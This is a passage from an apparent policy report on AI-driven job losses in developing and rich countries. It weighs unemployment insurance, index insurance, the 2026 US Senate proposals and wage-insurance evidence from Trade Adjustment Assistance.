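A separate score measures the threat to people's livelihoods, on a scale from −1 to 1. Paid tasks average 0.48. Unpaid tasks, such as writing proposals to win a job, average −0.49 because AI saves time on them. Unpaid tasks make up about 28% of the work, and the combined score is 0.214. The score is an index built from judgments about tasks, not a share of jobs, so Latif's reading of it as a threat to roughly a fifth of platform work is doubtful. The offset from unpaid work is also doubtful, because if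 AI helps every freelancer write proposals faster, clients may receive more proposals without any freelancer winning more work.

| Occupation | Modelled threat to livelihood | Workers' own worry about losing work to AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |

Writers were the safest group in the model but the most worried in the survey. They may have been right to worry. A web developer told Latif that the workload had dropped at first, especially for writing, before some clients came back because of poor quality. Control over one's workload and satisfaction with one's finances, not experience or education, best predicted confidence in finding future work. Freelancers with many good reviews attract more clients, so newcomers and people with few reviews would probably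 feel a fall in demand first.

One interviewee answered customers for an American firm until it automated the service and moved her to back-end work. She kept her income, but said remote staff did not get the medical and pension benefits her American colleagues had. Another freelancer became a virtual assistant because a three-month maternity leave was too short to care for a sick newborn. Neither has much to fall back on if the next change reduces her income.

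The survey was small and not random, and it covered only people still active on the platforms, so it missed anyone AI had already driven out. The fieldwork dates from 2024, and the trend appears to have worsened since then. The World Bank cites a report that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace.

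### People whose own jobs AI cannot do

In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of them farm, sell goods or serve food. Their AI exposure scores are low, but people who lose office jobs would move into the same work and compete with them.

If half of what Grace earns from her clothes stall comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the stalls next to hers, her neighbours lose $100 a month between them, or $1,800 over the eighteen months. That adds four and a half months of her old pay to the eleven she lost herself. If the losses in the table grew in the same proportion, the total for the poorer country would rise from 495 months' pay to almost 700. The one-half share is a guess, and it would be smaller in a growing city. Nobody would count the neighbours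 as victims of AI, and they would be less able to help Grace when she needed it.

Families that live on money from a relative abroad are easy to miss because their risk depends on the job market where the relative works. A farming family in Ghana may face almost no exposure at home, but if a daughter is an office clerk in London, part of the family's income depends on a high-income job market, where 14.2% of jobs are at risk. Money from a relative who works as a nurse or builder is safer for now.

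Money from relatives overseas matters most in bad times. In a 2007 study of Philippine households, Dean Yang and HwaJung Choi found that it made up for roughly 60% of the income lost to bad rainfall. A family whose relative loses an office job abroad therefore loses both income and much of its insurance against drought. Yang also studied the 1997 Asian crisis, when exchange rates suddenly changed what migrants' wages were worth at home. Philippine families whose money from abroad rose in value kept children in school longer and sent fewer to work. A fall would presumably do the reverse, although nobody has yet measured this for migrants displaced by AI.

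### Young people who lose a route into better work

For many school leavers in poor countries, a call centre job is a way out of farming or street trading. In an experiment published in 2012, Robert Jensen sent recruiters for India's outsourcing firms to randomly chosen villages for three years. Young women in those villages were less likely to marry or have children during that time than women in the other villages, and more likely to take a job or continue their education. Although there were few of these jobs, the prospect of getting one changed what families thought was worth doing for their daughters.

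If that works in reverse, AI could harm families long before anyone loses a job. Parents who hear that the call centres have stopped hiring may see less reason to pay for another year of English lessons. Studies cited by the World Bank found that the fall in job postings in India and China after generative AI arrived was concentrated in entry-level jobs. Layoff counts leave out young people who were never hired, such as Lena, who didn't get the call-centre job.

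About 1.2 billion people in emerging markets will reach working age over the next decade, but the World Bank expects about 420 million new jobs. Office work provides a small share of jobs but has been an important source of growth. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services contributed 2% of jobs and 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. In parts of the Middle East and North Africa, youth unemployment is above 25% and many of the unemployed are educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become centres for exporting services, so they could lose a lot if AI disrupts this kind of work.

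### A lifeline for some, a loss for others

Indermit Gill, chief economist of the World Bank, says that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline". The argument is that poor countries are short of expert advice, which AI can supply. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones produced nearly a year's extra learning in eight months, at about $5 a pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, better weather forecasts led some farmers to invest up to a third more and saved others as much as $560 each. The Ghanaian maize growers similarly invested more once they had insurance, and farmers far outnumber call-centre workers.

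Still, there is little evidence that such tools raise the incomes of poor people in general. When researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those already doing well did better, but those who were struggling did worse because they tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their shops. Even in the most optimistic scenario the World Bank reports, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries, compared with 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies.

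The opposing worry is about a smaller number of families. A formal wage in a poor country often pays for parents, siblings' school fees and a cousin's hospital bill, and no insurance replaces it if the job is lost. These families could lose a great deal even if the country as a whole gains, because the farmers who benefit from better forecasts are usually not Grace's relatives and have no reason to support her. Much of the saving from replacing her would also go to a company abroad, which Kenya cannot easily tax.

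The gains would probably reach more people than the losses, at least while AI does mostly office work, but they will not by themselves compensate the people who lose out. Few call-centre workers could move straight into the jobs that AI creates. In 2024, 40% of job advertisements asking for AI skills in low- and middle-income countries were for software developers, systems analysts and web developers.

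### Where to look for them

In rich countries, officials can start with tax, payroll and benefit records. In many low- and middle-income countries, 60% to 80% of workers are outside formal social insurance, so officials cannot rely on one list and need different ways to find different groups.

| Group | Where to start | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre and back-office staff | Payrolls and contribution records of firms that sell services abroad | How many people live on each wage |
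| Public-sector clerks | The government's own payroll | Which tasks it plans to automate, and when |
| Online freelancers | Platforms' payment records, with the workers' consent | Earnings over a year, since a single month can mislead |
| Informal traders and workers | Surveys of markets near large offices, before any layoffs | Takings now, as a baseline for later |
| Families living on remittances | A question added to household surveys | The relative's occupation and country |
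| School leavers | Exam records matched with contribution records | Who has no formal job a year later |

Shortcuts can go wrong, as in Bangladesh, where an AI system that used mobile phone records identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did. The World Bank suggests extending coverage first to formal employees, large firms and major platforms, where governments have the most capacity, and then to others. That is practical, but it puts Grace's neighbours last, and they might need help in the same month as she does. A government that expects a call centre to close could survey the nearby markets while it registers the staff.

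## Insuring against the loss of a job

Homeowners can easily buy fire insurance, but hardly any firms sell policies that pay out when an employer dismisses someone. The private cover that exists is mostly narrow, such as policies that make a borrower's loan repayments for a few months.

### Why insurers stay out

Suppose an insurer offers the 100 people in a call centre $10,000 each if they lose their jobs within a year. Eighty of them have a 2% chance of dismissal. The other 20 have a 15% chance because they answer the simple queries on which the company is testing a chatbot. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone the average cost, $460. That is a poor deal for the 80, whose expected payout is $200, and many decline. As they drop out, the average cost of covering the remaining customers rises, and if all 80 leave, the price reaches $1,500. Economists use the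 term adverse selection for this tendency of the people most likely to claim to be the most eager to buy insurance.

In 2017, Nathaniel Hendren used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to lose their jobs in the next year. Their answers helped predict who did, even after he accounted for age, occupation, pay and other facts an insurer could check. He calculated that a private insurance market could survive only if buyers would pay at least 75% more than the expected payout, and he thought they would not.

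Moral hazard can lengthen job searches, and it can also lead a worker who wants to quit anyway to ask a friendly manager to record the resignation as a layoff. An insurer covering job losses from AI would also face many claims at once, as the factory fund did, and could not use past records to price the risk.

### Paying when the rain fails

Farm insurers in poor countries have tried to avoid some of these problems with index insurance, which pays every policyholder when a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station, crosses a set level. A farmer can't change the rain and knows little more than the insurer about next year's monsoon. The insurer doesn't need to inspect the fields. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that a policyholder's payout won't match the loss, because the station may record plenty of rain while a farm ten miles away stays dry.

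Few farmers buy rainfall insurance. Shawn Cole and co-authors tested it in trials in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, published in 2013. Only 5% to 10% of households in the study areas had bought a policy, though most named drought as their greatest risk. Cutting the price by 10% raised the number of buyers by about 10%, but the researchers calculated that most households would still not buy a policy priced as fairly as ordinary American insurance. Giving people enough cash to buy one policy more than doubled purchases, and a recommendation from someone the villagers trusted raised them by about a third. Most buyers took a single policy, which covered a small part of their farm income.

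Refusing index insurance may be sensible. Suppose a farmer harvests $1,000 worth of grain in a good year and $400 worth in a bad one, and a policy costs $60. If his crop fails but the weather station records enough rain, the policy pays nothing and he has $340, less than he would have without insurance. Daniel Clarke showed in 2016 that very cautious people, who care most about the worst year, may want no index insurance at all for this reason.

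The people who did receive payouts seem to have gained a great deal. Sarah Janzen and Michael Carter studied herders in northern Kenya whose insurance paid out during the 2011 drought, after satellite images of vegetation implied that many animals had died. Researchers had earlier given out discounts on the insurance at random, which let Janzen and Carter separate its effect from differences between people who buy it and people who don't. Insurance made better-off herders 96 percentage points less likely to sell animals, and poorer ones 49 points less likely to cut back on food. An effect of 96 points is close to the largest possible, and some of the answers were about what families expected to do in the coming months, so the direction is more reliable than the size. But selling animals and cutting back on food are the two harmful responses that families in Burkina Faso and Ethiopia had to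 choose between.

Basis risk was still large in the same scheme. Nathaniel Jensen, Christopher Barrett and Andrew Mude found in 2016 that policyholders still carried an average of 69% of their risk from severe losses, mostly because animals die for reasons that satellite images don't show.

### Could an occupation have an index?

The economist Robert Shiller proposed something similar for workers in his 2003 book *The New Financial Order*. His "livelihood insurance" would pay people when an index of incomes in their occupation fell. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular dismissal, which may not be possible to do reliably. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* raises this doubt about several bills before the US Congress.

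Suppose a policy pays $6,000 to each of 1,000 call-centre workers whenever national employment in their occupation falls by 10% within a year, and that this happens in one year out of twenty. In that year 150 of the policyholders lose their jobs, and in each of the other years 30 do. In the bad year the insurer pays out $6 million, $5.1 million of it to people who still have jobs. In the other nineteen years 570 people lose their jobs and receive nothing. The policy therefore pays 150 of the 720 people who lose their jobs, about 21%.

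Each payment could be much larger if the index only determined when payments started, and workers then had to show that they had lost a job. The same $6 million would provide $40,000 for each of the 150. This would bring back some moral hazard, and the 570 would still need an ordinary benefit, so an occupational index looks more useful as a trigger inside a public scheme than as the basis for insurance people buy.

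Timing, data and trust are further obstacles. Workers could wait to buy insurance until they heard of a chatbot that threatened their jobs, so an insurer would have to sell cover years ahead and stop selling it early. American statistics on employment by occupation combine three years of surveys, which can hide a sudden fall. Payroll companies such as ADP have faster figures, but only for their own clients. Few workers would trust a policy that had never paid anyone. In a later study, Cole and two co-authors found that Indian farmers bought more rainfall insurance in the year after their village had received a payout.

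### How the United States insures jobs

Governments avoid adverse selection by making insurance compulsory, so that workers in secure jobs cannot opt out. In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance program within federal rules. To qualify, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the previous twelve months, and be looking for work, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

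That last condition may become stricter. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in November, would require claimants to complete at least five search activities a week. The rule could help where jobs are plentiful. In the town where 500 people lose their jobs and employers advertise 50 a month, the 500 claimants would together have to complete almost 11,000 activities a month. Some of these could be activities other than contacting employers, but the rule would not increase the number of vacancies.

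States also choose the share of lost wages that benefits replace, but the maximum payment often matters more. In ten states the average benefit was below $300 a week in 2023, and in Mississippi it was below $221, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for more generous benefits. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12.

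The Extended Benefits programme is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks of payments when a state's unemployment is high. Its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times, Equitable Growth reports. In March 2020 new claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million a week, according to NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Congress had to improvise programmes for people the system did not cover and people whose benefits had run out, and a supplement to low payments.

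Employers pay for the regular benefits through payroll taxes. A firm usually pays a higher rate if its former staff claim more, which discourages layoffs but also gives the firm a reason to dispute claims. It pays no extra tax when it shrinks by not replacing people who leave, or when it decides not to hire Lena. After the 2007–2009 recession, many states had little left in their unemployment funds and cut benefits.

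### Effects on spending, job search and later pay

Unemployment benefits protect spending while they last. A 2019 study by Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used American bank account data to follow people through unemployment. Spending fell by about 6% when benefits began, then by less than 1% a month. It dropped by about 12% when benefits ran out, even though the date was predictable. Brazilian workers who received lump sums similarly failed to prepare. Ganong and Noel concluded that spending money on extra weeks of benefits was worth several times as much as spending it on higher weekly payments.

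The drawback of unemployment benefits is that people take longer to find work. David Card and co-authors studied claims in Missouri from 2003 to 2013, using the point at which the state's benefit reaches its maximum. The benefit rises with past earnings up to that point and then stays flat, so a sudden bend in the length of claims at the same point must come from the benefit. Before the recession, a 10% higher benefit lengthened claims by about 3.5%, or about five days on a 20-week claim. During the recession and its aftermath, it lengthened them by 6.5% to 9%.

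That result counts against the argument that moral hazard matters less when jobs are scarce. One possible reason for it is that emergency extensions were then in force, so people could receive a higher weekly payment for longer. The study also follows individuals, so it does not count the vacancies that slower searchers leave for other people. By contrast, Equitable Growth cites Californian records from 2000 to 2020 in which benefits did little to discourage work.

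A longer job search isn't always harmful. Raj Chetty estimated in 2008 that about 60% of the extra time people spent out of work because of unemployment benefits came from a liquidity effect, meaning that people without savings could afford to look properly. In Austria, Card, Chetty and Andrea Weber found that a lump sum worth two months' pay reduced the rate at which people found work by 8% to 12%. People kept the money if they took a job, so it did not reward them for staying unemployed, and an insurer should not count the delay as abuse.

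If longer job searches led people to better jobs, their later pay should be higher, but Card, Chetty and Weber found no such gain. A later Austrian study by Arash Nekoei and Weber found that nine extra weeks of unemployment benefits raised new wages by about 0.5%, while Johannes Schmieder and co-authors found that much longer extensions in Germany lowered them by about 0.8%. Equitable Growth cites American research with more encouraging results for low-paid and less-educated workers. Because benefits raise or lower later pay only slightly, they should probably be judged by how well they protect a household during the search.

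### Who gets nothing

In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13% of unemployed workers received benefits in 2023, according to NELP. The national share is about one in four, according to an estimate in an opinion article on the news site Common Dreams. Some of the unemployed people without benefits have used them up and are still looking for work. In Florida and North Carolina, 55% of claimants used up their benefits before finding a job.

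Others never qualify for unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed Americans, including independent contractors, at 16.5 million in 2025. They usually have no cover because no employer pays the tax for them. New entrants such as Lena have no earnings to replace. About 2.7 million people a year leave education with a new diploma or degree and could be in her position if they all looked for work. Part-time workers and people returning from illness or caring for relatives may have earned too little in the past year to qualify.

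The Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2022 that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year had not applied for unemployment benefits. Some would not have qualified, but others were confused by the rules or deterred by the forms. The share of lost wages that benefits replace is 8.4% lower for Black claimants than for white claimants, and states with more Black workers tend to have stricter rules.

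These gaps are a policy choice. When Congress opened benefits to the self-employed and gig workers in 2020, the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88%. The share was still only 25% in Florida, compared with 90% in California. Equitable Growth blames Florida's short time limit on benefits, so an emergency expansion works less well where the state scheme is weak.

In Brazil, only registered employees can claim unemployment insurance, so a street trader or an unregistered shop assistant who loses work gets nothing. In a 2021 study, François Gerard and Gustavo Gonzaga compared similar workers who were entitled to different lengths of benefit. Longer benefits delayed the return to registered jobs, but the delay cost less than in the United States, and least in the parts of Brazil with the most informal work. Most people there would not have found another registered job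 quickly anyway, so most of the extra money went to claimants who would have been without one even with shorter benefits. Economists had long suspected that insurance would be especially wasteful in countries with many informal workers, because people could draw a benefit while working off the books.

This suggests that a benefit for registered staff like Grace, the Nairobi call-centre worker, need not be too costly to run. It would not help the clothes sellers whose customers she took.

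### The American proposals of 2026

On 23 October 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden, released a plan to widen this system because of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to pay at least 26 weeks of benefits at 75% of past earnings. States could still cap payments, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. These standards would apply from January 2028 at the latest.

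Ana lost $18,000 in wages during her six-month search. The table shows what she would receive under her own benefit, under Florida's rules (at most $275 a week), and under the Act.

| | Weekly benefit | Weeks | Total | Share of lost wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's benefit | $346 | 26 | $9,000 | 50% |
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | 18% |
| The Act | $519 | 26 | $13,500 | 75% |

The Act also includes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). In an earlier bill on which the Act builds, the allowance was $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, and new entrants to the workforce could claim it, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator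 Bennet's office. Lena would gain more from this allowance than from anything else in the package, provided she kept looking for work. People who qualify but never apply would gain little from a higher benefit.

A new bill would create Transition Wages, a programme giving workers displaced by AI up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, according to Blake (2026), *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before the bill, warns that a programme only for AI would struggle to define who is eligible and could lapse whenever Congress had to renew it. The Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, would instead raise benefits, lengthen them and standardise eligibility for everyone. NELP also argues against adding new schemes on top of the existing one. The general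 approach seems better, because a worker's rent is the same whether she lost her job to a chatbot or to a recession, and because it avoids disputes over the cause of each layoff.

Blake wrote in October that the bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. This improves the bill's chances, though it would still need the president's signature.

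*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) goes further and proposes letting certified unions and worker centres run their own funds alongside those of the states. Workers could choose one of these funds, which would then receive their payroll contributions. The fund would pay benefits, match people with jobs and arrange retraining. A union that knows its members could help those who would otherwise never apply for benefits. The funds would also bring unions new members, which is part of their purpose. In a poll by a research firm and the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters backed the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

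Several European countries have union-linked funds of this kind, known as Ghent systems after the Belgian city. Their record points to problems with letting workers choose their cover. The first such funds, which unions ran without state money in the late nineteenth century, had the usual flaws of voluntary private insurance, according to People's Policy Project's *Is the Ghent Unemployment System a Good Idea* (2023). In Sweden, where joining a fund is still voluntary, Camille Landais, Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors found in 2021 that workers who bought the fuller cover had more than twice the unemployment risk of those who kept the basic benefit. Tomas Berglund, of the University of Gothenburg, reports that Sweden's state benefit has shrunk while occupational and private top-ups have grown. In a theoretical model by Saha and Schöb (2015), union funds each cut their benefits to keep out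 other unions' jobless members, until all pay too little.

Hertel-Fernandez's proposal avoids some of this because the state would transfer enough money to cover each fund's benefits. If the transfer depended only on members' own contributions, a call-centre union would be in the same position as the factory fund when chatbots arrived. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, a fuller version, would add separate AI displacement benefits and tax AI platforms to pay for them. This brings back the problem of proving that AI caused a job loss.

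### A shock that never fires the trigger

The longest benefits in the Act depend on the unemployment rate. Blake reports that payments could last 52 weeks once the rate reaches 8.5%. The 2025 bill also extends benefits at several lower rates, starting with 13 extra weeks at 5.5%, and adds 13 weeks if the national rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. We assume that the Act keeps all of these extensions and that the extra weeks are added to the regular 26.

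Suppose the United States had a labour force of 1,000,000 people, of whom 40,000, or 4.0%, were unemployed. Over two years, AI removes 30,000 office jobs, mostly because firms stop replacing people who leave. Of the 30,000 people who would have held those jobs, half take lower-paid or part-time work, 9,000 give up looking and 6,000 are unemployed. The unemployment rate is then 46,000 out of 991,000, or 4.6%. That is a rise of about 0.3 points a year, so neither the ladder nor the half-point rule adds any weeks of benefits.

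If people kept dividing in the same proportions, the losses would have to be far larger before the ladder did anything.

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefit | Jobs lost before the rate gets there | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 69,000 | 7% |
| 6.5% | 26 | 114,000 | 11% |
| 7.5% | 39 | 157,000 | 16% |
| 8.5% | 52 | 200,000 | 20% |

If everyone who lost a job kept searching without success, 45,000 losses would be enough to bring the unemployment rate to 8.5%. These proportions are hypothetical, but people leaving the labour force also held down the American rate in 2026. Losing 200,000 jobs quickly would trigger the half-point rule early, while slow losses would go unnoticed.

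Even at 4.6% unemployment, people still searching for work would need the extra weeks of benefits. With a 25% chance of finding a job each month, 18% of claimants are still out of work after six months, when the regular benefit ends. If fewer vacancies cut that chance to 15%, 38% are. Unemployment hardly changes even though this share doubles, because employers are dismissing fewer people as well as hiring fewer.

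A trigger based on the share of claimants who exhaust their benefits would be met in this case, and state offices could calculate that share from their own payment records. The trigger would have to compare each state's share with its own past levels, because a state that pays benefits for only 12 weeks always has many claimants who exhaust them. A trigger could also use vacancies per jobseeker, which might change earlier.

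Neither would help the 15,000 people who took worse jobs. Joe earned $3,000 a month and now earns $2,400 working full time. The Act lets people who work part time claim a partial benefit, but only if they earn less than their weekly benefit would be, which for Joe is equivalent to $2,250 a month. He doesn't qualify because he works full time and earns more than that. Only insurance that covers the wage gap itself would help him.

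## Insuring against lower pay in the next job

Unemployment benefits end when a claimant starts a new job, so they don't cover most of a lasting loss in earnings. Suppose Helen, a 52-year-old office administrator, loses a $50,000 job and six months later takes one at $35,000. A benefit with a 50% replacement rate pays her $12,500 during the search. If her pay never recovers, she will lose $15,000 a year in the new job, or $150,000 over ten years.

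Wage insurance is usually designed to cover half the gap between old and new pay for two years, which would give Helen $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in all. The American scheme, which Congress let lapse in 2022, capped the total at $10,000.

| Scheme | Share of ten-year loss covered if Helen's pay never recovers ($150,000) | Share covered if the gap closes steadily over ten years ($82,500) |
|---|---|---|
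| Half the gap for two years | 10% | 17% |
| The same, capped at $10,000 | 7% | 12% |
| Half the gap for ten years | 50% | 50% |

Two years of payments therefore leave most of a lasting loss uncovered. They could still help someone like Joe a great deal. He would get $300 a month towards his $600 gap, or $7,200 over two years, which might buy him another car and let him apply for better jobs further away.

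Wage insurance also changes how people look for work. While the payments last, a $30,000 job would bring Helen $40,000. If she had planned to refuse anything below $40,000, she might now accept somewhat less. She probably wouldn't go as low as $30,000, because the payments end and a better offer might come. She also has a reason to search harder, since every offer below her old pay is now worth more to her.

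### Workers who lost their jobs at about 50

The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. From 2009 its permanent wage insurance scheme was open to workers who were at least 50 when they started a new job and earned no more than $50,000 in it. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above and just below that age. When officials approved a plant's application, everyone who lost a job there in the relevant period qualified for TAA, so workers could not choose which side of the age cutoff they were on. The researchers left out workers who would turn 50 within 18 months of losing their jobs, because some of them became eligible while searching for work.

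Disability benefits complicated the comparison because Americans can get them more easily from age 50, and recipients tend to work less. Hyman and colleagues therefore also studied workers whose plants had applied for TAA and been refused. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so any change at 50 among them probably came from the disability rules. The two groups together included 76,500 people.

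Two years after the job loss, earnings as a share of old pay were 7.0 percentage points higher just above the age limit of 50 than just below it in the approved group, and 7.1 points lower in the refused group. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, about 14 points, so half of it depends on the refused workers being a fair comparison. The study tested this at 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules don't change. Earnings in the approved group were lower just above 55 than just below it, by about as much as in the refused group at 50, which supports the comparison.

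Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared by the fourth. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more than workers just below the age limit, who earned $68,630. These figures exclude the insurance payments, which averaged only about $5,600 for those who received any. About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from spending more time employed, since eligible workers returned to work after an average of 15 months instead of 18.

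Hyman and colleagues conclude that the scheme more than paid for itself. It cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and brought the government $10,818 in lower benefit spending and higher taxes. But slightly over half of that gain came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which people in TAA could draw for up to two and a half years while they trained. Most Americans' benefits run out within six months, so the government saves no benefits if they return to work in month 15 instead of month 18. Without that saving, the extra tax might only just cover the cost, since $18,260 of extra earnings yields about $3,500 at the 19.3% income tax rate the researchers use.

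Schemes elsewhere achieved less. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap between old and new pay for two years, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and few managed it. More than 30% of eligible Americans who found work took longer than that, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

### Would it work for office clerks?

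About 35% of the approved TAA workers were women, compared with about 86% of the exposed American workers with low adaptive capacity, most of whom are clerks. This may not matter much, because Hyman and colleagues found no significant variation in the effect by sex, race, education or local unemployment. Age is a more serious limit, because the study measures the effect at 50. Wage insurance made no difference to how many 50-year-olds changed industry, but a 30-year-old might respond differently, perhaps by using the payments to start again in a growing industry.

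Clerks may also be unable to avoid AI's effects by changing industry. About 69% of the comparison workers who found jobs had changed industry within four years. A secretary could once have moved from a steel firm to a hospital and kept doing similar work, but AI could reduce the demand for secretaries in both.

The results are least likely to carry over if many people lose their jobs at the same time. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans making new unemployment claims were eligible for the TAA scheme, so they took few vacancies from anyone else. In the town with 500 displaced workers and 50 openings a month, wage insurance would give all 500 a reason to find work faster but wouldn't create any openings. It would still make a low-paid job easier to live on. But the scheme might no longer pay for itself, because most of the public savings came from people spending less time out of work.

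### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Wage insurance was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in 1962 and spent most of its money on retraining and longer unemployment benefits. President Kennedy had argued that workers should not bear the full cost of freer trade. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in roughly the first six years. Congress had tightened the eligibility rules while negotiating the law, and the commission in charge interpreted them even more strictly.

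Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years under President Reagan. Far fewer people applied afterwards, possibly because many thought the programme no longer existed.

TAA was still much too small when Chinese imports surged. The imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. In one survey, only 53% of eligible workers knew that wage insurance existed. TAA lapsed in 2022, after Congress had for years treated it as a bargaining chip in trade negotiations.

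Retraining under TAA seems to have helped the people who got it. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose petitions went almost at random to officials with very different approval rates. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in pay during training, then earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor instead found a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession, and could not rule out hidden differences between participants and non-participants.

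*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that, for workers of about 50, wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. TAA spent an average of about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022, nearly five times the average wage insurance payment.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Older evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) give their argument some support. But the concern about idleness applies more to long-lasting benefits than to wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work.

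### Proving that AI caused the layoff

TAA officials could demand a company's confidential records, but they still had to use a lot of judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They disagreed so much that a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on which official handled the petition. Hyman's study was possible only because of this disagreement.

AI would make these decisions harder. Suppose a call centre with 300 staff loses a client that accounts for 20% of its calls, and in the same month installs a chatbot that can answer 20% of the remaining calls. It now needs 192 people, so 108 lose their jobs. Either change alone would have eliminated 60 jobs. The chatbot caused 48 or 60 of the 108 losses, depending on which change the official counts first, and nobody could tell which workers lost their jobs because of it.

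Employers would also have reasons to misreport why they laid people off. Managers would blame AI if that got departing staff a better benefit at no cost to the firm, but would blame something else, such as a lost client, if the firm had to pay a levy on AI layoffs.

Under several proposals, eligibility would still depend on whether AI caused the loss. *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo by Horwitz and Moller (2026) for the think tank Third Way, proposes federal wage insurance for people over a certain age who take lower-paid work "due to AI disruption". *Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes wage insurance, retraining and longer unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI. Equitable Growth suggests that officials could presume that anyone who loses a job in a high-risk occupation is eligible. This would be much faster than checking the cause of each job loss, but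 it requires a list of risky occupations, and the available exposure scores conflict.

As with unemployment benefits, wage insurance would be simpler if it didn't test why workers lost their jobs. It needs only a worker's old and new wages, which American employers already report to the state for unemployment insurance. Dropping the test would also be fairer, since Equitable Growth points out that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI more generously than a low-paid one who lost a job for another reason.

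### What broader insurance might cost

The economist Robert Litan has been proposing versions of wage insurance since the 1980s. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution in October 2026, he estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers from the disruption AI may bring to the labour market. Hyman and colleagues list several of his earlier proposals among those that would pay similar amounts to the TAA scheme, for similar periods.

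A rough calculation suggests that it would be affordable to offer every long-serving worker insurance on the TAA scheme's terms, whatever the cause of the job loss. About 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years. If two-thirds find work and half of those earn less than before, about 370,000 would qualify. At $5,600 each, insuring them would cost about $2 billion a year, compared with the $441 million TAA spent in 2021. Covering people with shorter service would cost more.

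Suppose AI displaced all 6.1 million of the exposed workers with low adaptive capacity over three years. If two-thirds found worse-paid jobs and each received the full $10,000, the scheme would cost about $14 billion a year. If only one-third found work, it would cost about $7 billion, because more people would get nothing. A low cost in the worst case therefore doesn't count in the scheme's favor. Any plan for transition insurance should be checked for what it would pay someone who looks for work for two years and finds none.

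### Would employers pay less?

Wage insurance might in effect subsidise low pay. If a shop cuts its starting wage by $1 an hour, a displaced clerk whose insurance covers half the gap between old and new pay loses only 50 cents and is less likely to turn the job down. TAA provides no evidence on this, because so few workers were eligible and employers didn't know who they were. In most towns the shop also has to attract uninsured applicants, which limits how far it can cut pay. In a town where most applicants were displaced clerks, it could cut pay further, and its uninsured workers might earn less too. A minimum wage would set a floor on pay.

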